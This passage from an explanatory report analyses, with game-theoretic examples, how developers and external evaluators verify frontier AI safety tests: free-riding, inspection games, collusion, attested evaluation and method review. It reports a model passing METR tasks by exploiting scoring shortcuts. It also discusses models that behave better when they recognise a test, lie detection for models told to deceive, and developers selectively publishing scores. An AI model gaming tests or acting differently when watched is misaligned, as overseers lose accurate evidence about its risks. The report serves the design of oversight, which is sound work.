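In the theorem, rewarding proof attracts no liars because a liar can't obtain it, but a developer with a dangerous model can obtain a clean evaluation. A search that succeeds one time in five was enough to deter concealment by the earlier developer, whose release is worth 100 and who would lose 20 by disclosing a hazard. If the regulator skips its search whenever the developer presents a clean evaluation, and a developer hiding the hazard gets one 30% of the time, the search must succeed 29% of the time in the remaining cases to deter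 concealment. If weak testing let the developer get a clean evaluation more than 80% of the time, even a search that never failed would not deter concealment, and the regulator would have to search some of the developers that had presented clean evaluations.

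## What happens when developer and evaluator have different reasons to check?

In the theorem, the principal decides what the agent gains by finding proof. A developer and an external evaluator also have their own reasons to look for flaws, or to avoid finding them. These reasons affect how hard each one works when it knows the other is testing too.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw before release can fix it before customers or attackers discover it, which may save it from lawsuits and protect its reputation. A good result from an outside test can also bring in business. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who founded an institute to promote audits, told Fortune (2026) that large companies may demand audits of the models they buy. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a statement by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for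 licensed private verifiers, lists legal clarity and a signal that others trust as benefits for developers that opt in.

However, testing delays the release, and a serious finding delays it further. The developer also bears only part of the harm a flaw can cause, because the damage may exceed everything it owns.

An evaluator may earn a fee, and its reputation improves when it finds something that others missed. If a model it passed later causes harm, its reputation suffers only if somebody traces the harm to a test it should have run. A government evaluator has a duty to the public and charges no fee, but without legal powers it depends on the developer for access to the next model, just as a private evaluator does. So an evaluator that does its job well by reporting a serious flaw may damage its own prospects.

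Both sides can also benefit when a check finds nothing because it wasn't thorough. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates models, warns in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that audits can create false confidence or serve as "safety washing", which makes a product look safer than it is.

### How each party's testing weakens the other's

An invented game shows how these stakes affect effort. A model may have a serious flaw, and the developer and evaluator each look for it without seeing the other's effort. The developer's effort, d, is its probability of finding the flaw if there is one, and the evaluator's effort, v, is defined the same way. An effort of e reduces a party's payoff by e²/2. The two searches succeed or fail independently, so the miss rate is (1 − d)(1 − v).

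A flaw that escapes both parties costs the developer A and the evaluator B, averaged over models with and without flaws. For example, if one model in ten has a flaw and each escaped flaw costs the developer 5, then A is 0.5. The developer wants to make

A(1 − d)(1 − v) + d²/2

as small as possible. Its extra effort prevents a loss only in cases where the evaluator would have missed the flaw, so it stops when its marginal cost, d, equals A(1 − v). The evaluator does the same, and their efforts solve

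d = A(1 − v) and v = B(1 − d).

| Who loses what | Developer's effort | Evaluator's effort | Miss rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer works alone and loses 0.5 if a flaw escapes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Each loses 0.5 if a flaw escapes both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.111 |
| As above, but the developer loses only 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Developer loses 0.5 for any flaw it missed, evaluator only if the flaw escapes both | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.156 |
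| Each loses 0.5 for any flaw it missed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

When an evaluator with the same stakes joins a developer that has been working alone, the developer cuts its effort from 0.5 to 0.33. Each party relies on the other, which economists call free-riding, so the miss rate falls only from 0.5 to 0.44. If both kept their effort at 0.5, it would fall to 0.25. Free-riding doesn't require either party to be lazy or dishonest, since each is responding sensibly to the other's work.

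A developer that loses only 0.2 from an escaped flaw finds just 11% of flaws, and the evaluator, knowing that the developer is also testing, cuts its own effort from 0.5 to 0.44. The miss rate is 0.49, almost the same as if the evaluator had worked alone.

Sharing verification can do harm if the parties overestimate how different their tests are. Suppose each chooses an effort of 0.33 because it believes their misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses is actually above 0.25, together they will miss more than half of all flaws, which is worse than one party working alone. The average correlation between the AI judges in Kohli's study was 0.39.

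The developer free-rides because it does equally well whether it finds the flaw or the evaluator does. A regulator can change this by imposing a penalty, P, when the evaluator finds something that the developer missed. The developer's effort is then

d = A(1 − v) + Pv.

If P equals A, the developer loses the same amount for every flaw it misses, so the evaluator's work no longer gives the developer a reason to do less. The developer's effort rises back to 0.5 and the miss rate falls to 0.375. The evaluator still free-rides, with an effort of 0.25. In Kattwinkel and Preusser's contract, the agent's bonus for its own proof has the same purpose.

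The penalty shouldn't be larger than A. Up to A, the developer gains, or at least loses nothing, when the evaluator finds a flaw the developer missed. Above A, the developer would prefer the evaluator to find nothing, so it has a reason to delay access or supply a poor version of the model. For a developer that loses only 0.2 from an escaped flaw, this happens once the penalty exceeds 0.2. A regulator that wants larger penalties therefore needs the power to demand access.

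The regulator could treat the evaluator the same way, by penalizing it for missing flaws that the developer found. Developers usually fix what they find before an outsider sees the model, so the regulator would have to give the evaluator an earlier version without revealing what the developer had found in it. Each party would then make an effort of 0.5, and the miss rate would be 0.25.

The total cost in this last case is twice the developer's cost when working alone, but the miss rate is half as high, so the two costs aren't comparable. One party working alone would need an effort of 0.75 to reach a miss rate of 0.25, at a cost of 0.281. When two parties share the work, each has a cost of 0.125, for a total of 0.25. At this miss rate, sharing lowers the total cost by 11% and lowers the cost to the party that used to work alone by 56%.

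Under these assumptions, sharing verification reduces total effort only if the regulator accepts a miss rate above about 17%. To reach a miss rate of 10%, one party would spend 0.405, while two would spend 0.234 each, or 0.468 together. The two parties find many of the same flaws, and this duplication grows as both become more thorough.

That threshold depends on the cost function, which lets one party find every flaw at a cost of 0.5. The last few flaws in a real model are probably much harder to find. If halving the miss rate always took the same additional effort, sharing would not change the total effort. If each halving took more effort than the last, sharing would save effort at every level.

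### Why an evaluator is tempted to skip the check

In this game, both parties always do some testing. An evaluator that must choose between a full audit and none will want to skip the audit if it expects the developer to be honest, which gives the developer less reason to be honest.

Economists call this an inspection game. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use one to study a language model that solves problems and another that decides whether to flag the answers. The same mathematics applies to a developer that can test thoroughly or skimp on testing. Suppose skimping saves the developer 1, an audit always exposes it, and the penalty is 4. The developer will skimp unless the chance of an audit is at least 25%. If an audit costs the evaluator 1 and exposing a developer that skimped is worth 5, the evaluator will audit only if the chance of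 skimping is at least 20%.

In the only stable outcome, neither party can predict what the other will do. The evaluator audits 25% of the time and the developer skimps 20% of the time. If the regulator raises the penalty to 10, the evaluator audits only 10% of the time, because that is enough to make the developer indifferent between skimping and checking fully. The developer still skimps 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the evaluator's incentive to audit, which the penalty doesn't change.

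| Can the evaluator bind itself? | Penalty | Chance of an audit | Chance of skimping | Chance of undetected skimping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| No | 10 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Yes | 4 | Just over 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | 10 | Just over 10% | 0% | 0% |

If the evaluator can't commit to an audit rate, the larger penalty reduces its effort but also reduces assurance, because more skimping goes undetected. If it can commit to auditing just often enough to make skimping the worse choice for the developer, the skimping stops, and the larger penalty reduces the evaluator's effort without reducing assurance. When the evaluator can't commit, the regulator would do better to lower the cost of audits or make successful ones more valuable to the evaluator. For example, cutting the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.5 lowers the rate of skimping from 20% to 10%.

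Real parties may not settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues note that players who adjust their behaviour gradually won't necessarily reach them, and propose continually changing the rewards in response to the players' behaviour.

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, find that both sides can gain when an auditor announces its plans. The auditor they study checks whether an AI company has removed the influence of people's personal data from a trained model after those people requested it. If the auditor keeps the number of inspections secret, that number can't influence how carefully the company deletes the data, so the auditor only compares the fines it expects to collect with the cost of inspecting, and may stop inspecting if the fines are too small. If it announces the number in advance and keeps to it, the company takes that number into account when deciding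 how carefully to delete the data. Lin and colleagues prove that this is more cost-effective for the auditor, and in their experiments the company also benefits. An evaluator of frontier models could likewise announce how much testing it will do without revealing the tests.

### Setting the standard of proof in advance

Commitment also affects how good the developer's evidence is. In *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, Preusser (2022) considers a principal that must accept or reject a proposal, and an agent that always wants it accepted. Earlier economists had found that commitment is worth nothing to the principal when the proposal's quality is already fixed, but Preusser's agent can influence that quality at a cost. In another reading of the model, the agent chooses how much to learn about a proposal and can then prove what it has learned.

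Suppose 90% of models are safe, and a regulator prefers to approve a model only if it is at least 95% likely to be safe. Unless the regulator has committed to a stricter rule, it will approve any model that reaches 95%. A developer that can tailor its testing will aim for exactly this figure. Of every 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and the tests need to catch just over 5 of them for 95% of the models that pass to be safe. At 95%, the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing, so the testing leaves it no better off than refusing every model.

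If the regulator commits to approving only models that are at least 99% likely to be safe, the developer has to catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous models. The regulator now gains from every approval. But it must be able to refuse a model that is 97% likely to be safe, even though it would prefer to approve it.

A higher standard can also discourage the developer from testing at all. To prevent this, Preusser's principal may promise to accept some proposals that turn out badly, which rewards the agent for its effort. A safety regulator would do better to pay for some of the tests. The principal gains nothing if it cannot commit, but this result depends on the agent being able to choose its evidence very precisely. Developers have less control over what their tests will show, so a regulator that cannot commit would probably still learn something useful.

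### Who checks the evaluator?

A regulator that relies on an external evaluator has to decide how often to check the evaluator's work, and it faces the same temptation to skip the checks. Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, study this problem in accounting. American accounting firms relied heavily on reviews by other firms until a 2002 law created a public inspector. Gao and colleagues treat the reviewers as experts who can often tell when an audit is poor but can't commit to checking it, while the public inspector can commit to checking audits but can't tell beforehand which ones are poor.

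In their model, an auditor tries to spot bad projects, and an overseer then verifies some of the projects the auditor passed. The auditor incurs a penalty if the overseer finds that it passed a bad one. The strength of each party's incentive is a number between 0 and 1. When both are 0.8, the formulas give the following results.

| Overseer | Auditor's effort | Overseer's effort on a bad project | Bad projects that pass both |
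|---|---|---|---|
| No insight, no commitment | 0.15 | 0.37 | 54% |
| Commitment only | 0.19 | 0.48 | 42% |
| Perfect insight only | 0.32 | 0.80 | 14% |

Without commitment or insight, the overseer assumes that a clean report is probably right and does little to verify it. The auditor expects this, so it also does little. Commitment raises the effort of both. Perfect insight works better still because the overseer can concentrate on the bad projects, but no real reviewer has it. Gao and colleagues show that the overseer should prefer expert review only if the experts' insight is good enough.

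When the auditor's incentive rises from 0.4 to 0.8, an overseer that has no insight and can't commit to its effort in advance trusts the auditor more and reduces its own effort slightly, from 0.38 to 0.37. An overseer that can commit increases its effort from 0.44 to 0.48, because the auditor now responds more strongly to the threat of oversight. A regulator that makes evaluators liable for poor work should therefore fix its own programme of checks in advance, or it will lose some of the benefit.

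For frontier models, expert review would probably mean that one evaluator reads another's transcripts and judges whether the tests were good. Few evaluators have the necessary skills, and those who do may be reluctant to criticize each other. Gao and colleagues leave such reciprocal favours out of their model but name them as a threat to independence.

### When the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet

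The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator reports whatever it finds. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies auditors who might make a deal with the manager they are supposed to check. Internal auditors cost shareholders nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but don't collude. The best contract may combine internal audits with random external ones.

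An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays is like the internal auditor, except that it isn't free. A government body with its own budget and a legal right of access is closer to the external auditor. The developer can reward a friendly evaluator without a bribe, by offering another contract or early access to the next model.

Kofman and Lawarree find that a larger punishment for the manager makes collusion harder to prevent, because the manager will pay more to avoid it. Suppose a developer would lose 20 if its evaluator reported a hazard. A regulator occasionally sends in a second, independent evaluator, who always discovers the hazard. If the first evaluator has hidden it, the developer then loses the 20 and the first evaluator loses 100. A deal to hide the hazard is worthwhile only if the developer expects to save more than the evaluator expects to lose, so the regulator can prevent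 deals by sending the second evaluator one time in six. If the developer's penalty rises to 50, the regulator must send the second evaluator twice as often, or one time in three.

These independent checks also require commitment. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that if the principal can't commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be useless, and even harsh penalties for fraud won't help. They conclude that this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

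*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between an auditor who misreports what it found and one who accepts payment in advance not to look. The second kind of collusion would be very hard to prove with a frontier model. An evaluator that runs only easy tests can write an entirely true report, so a second evaluator would have to check which tests were missing.

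Preventing all collusion may cost more than it is worth. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds for refusing bribes, although the honest ones would have refused anyway. If few auditors are dishonest, the principal may do better to tolerate some collusion. That makes sense for a company's accounts, but a regulator could hardly accept it where a single false report might allow a catastrophe.

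LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes several American proposals because developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer acting as the evaluator in the two-party game would therefore have a large B. But it can't lose more than the policy limit or its own capital, so it too would ignore much of the harm from the worst disasters. Insurance also lowers A, the developer's own loss, unless the premium depends closely on how well the developer tests.

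A regulator could instead assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a common fund, as researchers arranged for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Some evaluators have proposed minimum terms for their independence, including rules on pay and access.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market in which the evaluator becomes a company that sells services to developers. Six developers compete over 40 rounds. They can pay to submit several versions of a model and publish only the best score. They can also buy early information about how new benchmarks will be scored. If a developer submits ten equally good versions, luck alone will make the best score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer could exploit luck the same way by publishing the lowest of ten scores.

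Dave and colleagues ran this comparison twice with language models making the companies' decisions. In both runs, selling these services slightly widened the gap between benchmark scores and how well the models served their users. Average spending on safety fell by about one percentage point of the developers' budgets. One developer gained eight points of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. Market concentration fell in both runs. It rose on average in 30 runs where the companies followed simple rules, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Two runs are far too few to estimate the size of any effect, and the simulation concerns commercial benchmarks, not danger tests. Still, the simulation shows how a paying developer could benefit without asking the evaluator to lie.

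### Paying evaluators so that they keep looking

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that paying evaluators for each flaw they find would not get them to work hard. In their model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools, which cost 1 and detect an unsafe developer 60% of the time. An auditor without them detects nothing. Developers can see which auditors have invested, and may choose to be safe only when they face one that has.

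Bova et al. compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. With a bounty, it pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe developer. With what they call vigilant incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe developer. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following amounts on average.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant pay, good tools | Vigilant pay, no tools |
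|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only when the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty pays auditors only for catching unsafe developers. An auditor with good tools deters developers from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. Auditors then stop investing, and developers become unsafe again. Vigilant pay rewards auditors for deterring bad behaviour as well as detecting it. Under this scheme, when developers respond to the quality of the audit, an auditor earns 0.2 with good tools and nothing with poor ones.

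This conflicts with Zou's result that an expert should be paid only for proof. But Zou's expert investigates a fact that is already fixed, while the developers in Bova et al.'s model change their behaviour when they see a better auditor. So Zou's contract is a better guide to paying for one test of a finished model, and vigilant pay is a better guide to supporting evaluators over many years.

Vigilant pay doesn't always keep auditors alert. If developers are safe whatever the auditor does, an auditor without tools earns 1.2 and one with tools earns only 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and some developers eventually take advantage. If developers are always unsafe, an auditor with good tools loses money, because it still misses many unsafe developers and has to return its pay. A higher payment would fix this but would also encourage heavy auditing where the risks are low, which slows developers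 down for little benefit.

The government also has to find out when an evaluator has missed something, and Bova et al. assume that it monitors AI incidents closely enough to do so. It probably could for common failures, but a model may have a rare and catastrophic flaw for years before anyone exploits it, and by then taking back the evaluator's fee would achieve very little. The government would have to test evaluators another way, for instance by giving them models with known flaws. It would also be dealing with few developers, and Bova et al. find that their incentives have weaker effects when the market has about 10 AI companies instead of 50.

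## Can an evaluator use the developer's evidence without repeating the work?

An evaluator saves effort by using the developer's evidence only if checking that evidence takes less work than testing the model again. A developer's result can mislead because somebody altered it or because the test was too weak to find the danger, and most ways of checking catch only one of these problems.

### Re-running a random sample

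Suppose a developer runs 10,000 short test tasks and hands over the result of each one. The evaluator then picks some tasks at random, runs them itself and compares the results. If the developer altered a share p of its results, a sample of n tasks contains no altered result with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If 5% of the results were altered, a sample of 59 tasks gives the evaluator a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. If 1% were altered, the evaluator needs 299 tasks for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on how many results the developer reported, so the evaluator saves most on large tests. If running all 10,000 tasks costs 2, like the full audit in the debt example, re-running 299 costs about 0.06. In that example, authenticating proof was worthwhile as long as it cost less than 1.5.

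By the same formula, if all n rechecked results match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the developer altered less than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all its results. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) uses the same bound to certify that an AI system's failure rate is below a given limit.

The number of results a dishonest developer has to alter depends on its claim. To make a success rate of 30% look like 20%, it must report successes as failures in a tenth of all runs. These make up one in eight of the reported failures, so an evaluator that re-runs 23 randomly chosen failures has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the claim is that the model never completed a dangerous task, the developer may need to hide only one success, and a sample of 299 out of 10,000 runs would miss it 97% of the time.

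Language models also answer partly at random, so an honest result can change on a re-run. Suppose 10% of honest results change, and 10% of altered results match the re-run by luck. Altering 5% of the results then raises the share of mismatches from 10% to 14%. To tell 14% from 10% with a 5% risk of error either way, the evaluator needs about 700 re-runs instead of 59. It could instead regrade the developer's saved transcripts, but then it has to trust that they are genuine.

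Re-running a weak test will reproduce its results without exposing the weakness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by UK AISI in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could report its results honestly, and an evaluator who re-ran the test with the same budget would find nothing wrong.

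Re-running an evaluation also repeats errors in its scoring. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. Its first figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and OpenAI reports that removing those successes cut the figure to about 6 hours. A second run with automatic scoring would probably have given a figure close to 13 hours again.

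### Reviewing the method

Some experiments take too many resources to repeat, even in part. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes this as a way to estimate the worst harm that determined attackers could do with the model. Few organizations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for such an experiment. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

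METR (2025), one of the reviewers, read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on an earlier model, then questioned the researchers. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. Some recommendations led OpenAI to change the experiment. After METR asked for further checks on a test of whether models can spot errors in laboratory protocols, OpenAI replaced a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test.

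OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make in 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was wise. METR asked what results would put a model in OpenAI's "High" risk category. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. METR could therefore help strengthen the test without being able to tell how close the model came to failing.

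Reviewing a broader safety argument takes longer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. A small team received the report on February 11, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent its updated review for approval on March 4. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR pointed out that five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after follow-up questions.

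A review also depends on what the developer chooses to tell the evaluator. Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed. METR concluded that other experiments in the report might have undetected problems too. It could hardly have learned of the disclosed problems from the published scores, and a less forthcoming developer could have withheld them. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review.

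When a review finds a gap in the evidence, somebody still has to fill it. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. The report again relied on a survey of staff, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on this evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

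Method review may have been easier when models were weaker. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) worried that the models might be reasoning about misaligned goals in ways the tests wouldn't reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because of their limited capabilities. Reviewers of a more capable model have less reason to dismiss this possibility and may have to run their own experiments.

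An evaluator who only reads about an experiment also can't confirm that the developer ran it as described. An embedded evaluator could watch the experiment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, and watching experiments would fit that role. For tests that run entirely on computers, the evaluator can instead ask for technical proof that the developer ran them as described.

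### Attested evaluation

An attested evaluation produces a record, which outsiders can check, that a stated model took a stated test and got a stated score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Their procedure works like this:

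1. The enclave starts up and proves, with a signature from a key built into the hardware, that it is running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the model and of the test. Changing either one would change its fingerprint.
4. It signs a statement linking the fingerprints to the score and publishes it in a public log.

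The evaluator never sees the model's weights or shows the developer the test. This would help a regulator that wants to keep its official tests secret. Users can also check later that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Llama 3.1, a small open model, and three standard benchmarks. Testing in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, nearly 50 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and was about 100 times slower. Their introduction gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but their price table shows that figure for ordinary processors without the enclave. Most of the extra cost arose because the enclave couldn't use a GPU. They expected a version with secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing.

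Later measurements suggest that the secure hardware itself adds much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text in secure mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and neither paper measures a complete audit. Still, for a large automated test, a few percent of extra computing is far less than running everything twice.

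The parties have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but it also gives a thief more chances to steal the model, since the thief needs to break only one enclave.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer's computer generates a proof that the model's output follows from its weights and the input, and the evaluator can check the proof in much less time than it took to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Making the proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. This saves the evaluator effort but greatly increases the total effort.

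Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports times per parameter and token that are 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's, partly because it used a faster GPU. Unlike zkLLM, it doesn't yet keep the model's weights secret. The largest budget in UK AISI's hacking test is 100 million tokens. At *Sable*'s speeds, one GPU would still need 18 to 28 days to prove that many tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model.

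Lighter methods have the developer's computer commit to the calculation's intermediate values, so it can't change them later. With the protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI*, committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12, but the evaluator sees the values along only one path through the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to computing time for the developer and 0.1% for the evaluator. Methods like these could make it practical to check very large tests.

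None of these methods can establish that the test was any good. Bicakci (2026) makes the same distinction in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which applies secure hardware to research funding: attestation certifies that the right model processed the right input, but not that it made a good decision. If a developer chooses weak prompts and a small budget, the hardware will still certify the resulting low score. The evaluator therefore has to write the test or review it.

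The design by Schnabl and colleagues also releases only a single overall score. If METR had received only a score for GPT-5.4, it couldn't have discovered the shortcuts that inflated it. An evaluator has to see at least some transcripts to look for cheating, refusals or broken tasks. An uplift study can't run in an enclave, because it measures what people do.

### Making the developer stake something on its claim

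A regulator can also reduce testing by making false claims unprofitable. Singh and colleagues propose doing this with entry fees and licences. Suppose a model breaks the rules if it gives dangerous answers to at least 10% of certain requests. The provider pays 1 to enter the market, and its licence lets it earn 8.2 if the model answers 20 random requests safely and nothing otherwise. A model that fails 10% of the time passes the test 12% of the time, so on average its provider earns back only the 1 it paid. A model that fails 1% of the time passes 82% of the time, and its provider earns 6.7 on average.

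Without the stake, the regulator would need 29 requests to be 95% sure of catching a model that fails 10% of the time, but with it, 20 are enough to make entering unprofitable for the provider of such a model. This works only if the provider knows how often its model fails and the licence limits everything the provider can gain by passing. If passing also brought in investors or market share, a 12% chance of passing might well be worth the fee. Like other penalties, the stake doesn't reveal dangers that the developer hasn't found.

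deVadoss considers a company that declares what mix of requests its AI system will face, which determines the mix an auditor tests. Suppose the system fails on 1% of easy requests and 9% of hard ones, and half of its real requests are hard. Its true failure rate is 5%, but if the company declares that only a tenth are hard, the expected failure rate in the audit is 1.8%. The regulator later observes the real requests and charges a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the declared and actual mix.

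If certification is worth 1 to the company and the penalty has a weight of 5, the penalty for this lie is 1.6, so the lie isn't worth telling. A small lie may still benefit the company, because halving a lie cuts the penalty to a quarter. deVadoss proves that, except in special cases, no finite penalty makes the company completely honest. The penalty only limits how much failure the company can hide, in this example to 2.5 percentage points. The regulator has to quadruple the penalty to halve that limit.

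deVadoss also proposes a way to audit a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Before the system goes into use, the auditor secretly selects a random sample of the real tasks it will receive, and publishes a sealed record of the selection. Afterwards, it examines how the system handled those tasks. The model can't recognize the test because the tasks are real. The auditor still has to judge each outcome independently, and can do so only after the model is in use.

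This method suits common failures better than rare catastrophes. If biology questions make up 1% of requests, an auditor that needs 299 of them has to sample about 29,900 requests, and perhaps none will come from anyone trying to grow a virus. A company can also keep resubmitting an unacceptable system until it passes. If the system has a 5% chance of passing each audit, a company that submits it 14 times has a better than even chance of passing at least once. deVadoss tested these ideas only on synthetic data, without a language model.

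### Trading access for data and computing

An evaluator may also need less data if the developer gives it more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of each auditor, how many of the audited model's responses it received and how much of that model it could see. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the numerical scores behind it, to the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results of the model's calculation.

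In one task, the auditor estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. They trained 1,500 for another, in which the auditor had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the last task, the auditor had to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These models were sometimes instructed to answer true-or-false questions honestly and sometimes to deceive.

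The table gives the average error for the fairness gap. For the other tasks, it gives a detection score, which is the probability that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the auditor is large enough | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
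| Detect substituted responses | Score rises by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds 0.035 at most |

More queries can largely replace access when an auditor measures the fairness gap, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. But an auditor that sees only the final answers scores 0.5 at detecting substituted responses, however much data it has, because the developer chose a substitute that looks plausible. Re-running the query through the developer's service wouldn't help, because the developer could make the same substitution again. An attested evaluation would prevent the substitution by tying each response to the model and the input, so the developer might offer attestation instead of access in this case.

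Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. A developer that reveals one layer can therefore greatly reduce the data the evaluator must collect, but gains little for safety by revealing more. The trade-off between layers and transcripts varies between models. For Mistral's model, further layers kept helping, and additional transcripts could make up for having no hidden layers.

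These savings didn't carry over well to new kinds of lies. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the auditor had trained on to 0.67 on others. On lies in which a model picks a different answer because the user seems to intend harm, the score fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. More data usually made these scores slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned details specific to the first kind of lie.

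These experiments differ from frontier evaluations in important ways. The small classifiers have five inputs and three hidden layers, so their results are weak evidence about a model with many billions of parameters. The language models are much closer to frontier models, but they lied mostly because they were told to, and Goyal and colleagues didn't test for dangerous abilities, sandbagging or long tasks with tools. In these experiments, "computing" means the size of the auditor, whereas in UK AISI's hacking test what mattered was how much computing the model itself could use. Goyal and colleagues also note that other auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources.

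### Which work the evaluator can't skip

Checking the developer's evidence takes the least effort when a test consists of many small, automatic tasks. It is least able to replace the evaluator's own work when the question is whether the developer tried hard enough.

| Part of the evaluation | How to check it | Does the evaluator have to do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large automated test | Secure hardware, or a few hundred random re-runs | No |
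| Training a model to be as dangerous as possible | Review the method and transcripts | Usually not, but someone must confirm that the developer did the training as described |
| Running an uplift study | Review the design and re-score some participants' work | Usually not |
| Looking for cheating and scoring errors | Read a random sample of transcripts | Only in part |
| Deciding which dangers to test for | Compare with the evaluator's own list | Yes |
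| Drawing out the model's abilities | Try a different method | Yes, though on a smaller scale |

An evaluator can't check an uplift study by re-running random parts of it, because each participant provides only one result and reproducing the comparison would take a whole new group. The evaluator can still inspect how the developer assigned participants and regrade the participants' work without knowing who had the model.

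Deciding what to test for takes far less effort than running the tests, so having both the developer and the evaluator do it adds little work. The evaluator should probably write its own list of dangers before reading the developer's, since it may otherwise overlook whatever the developer missed.

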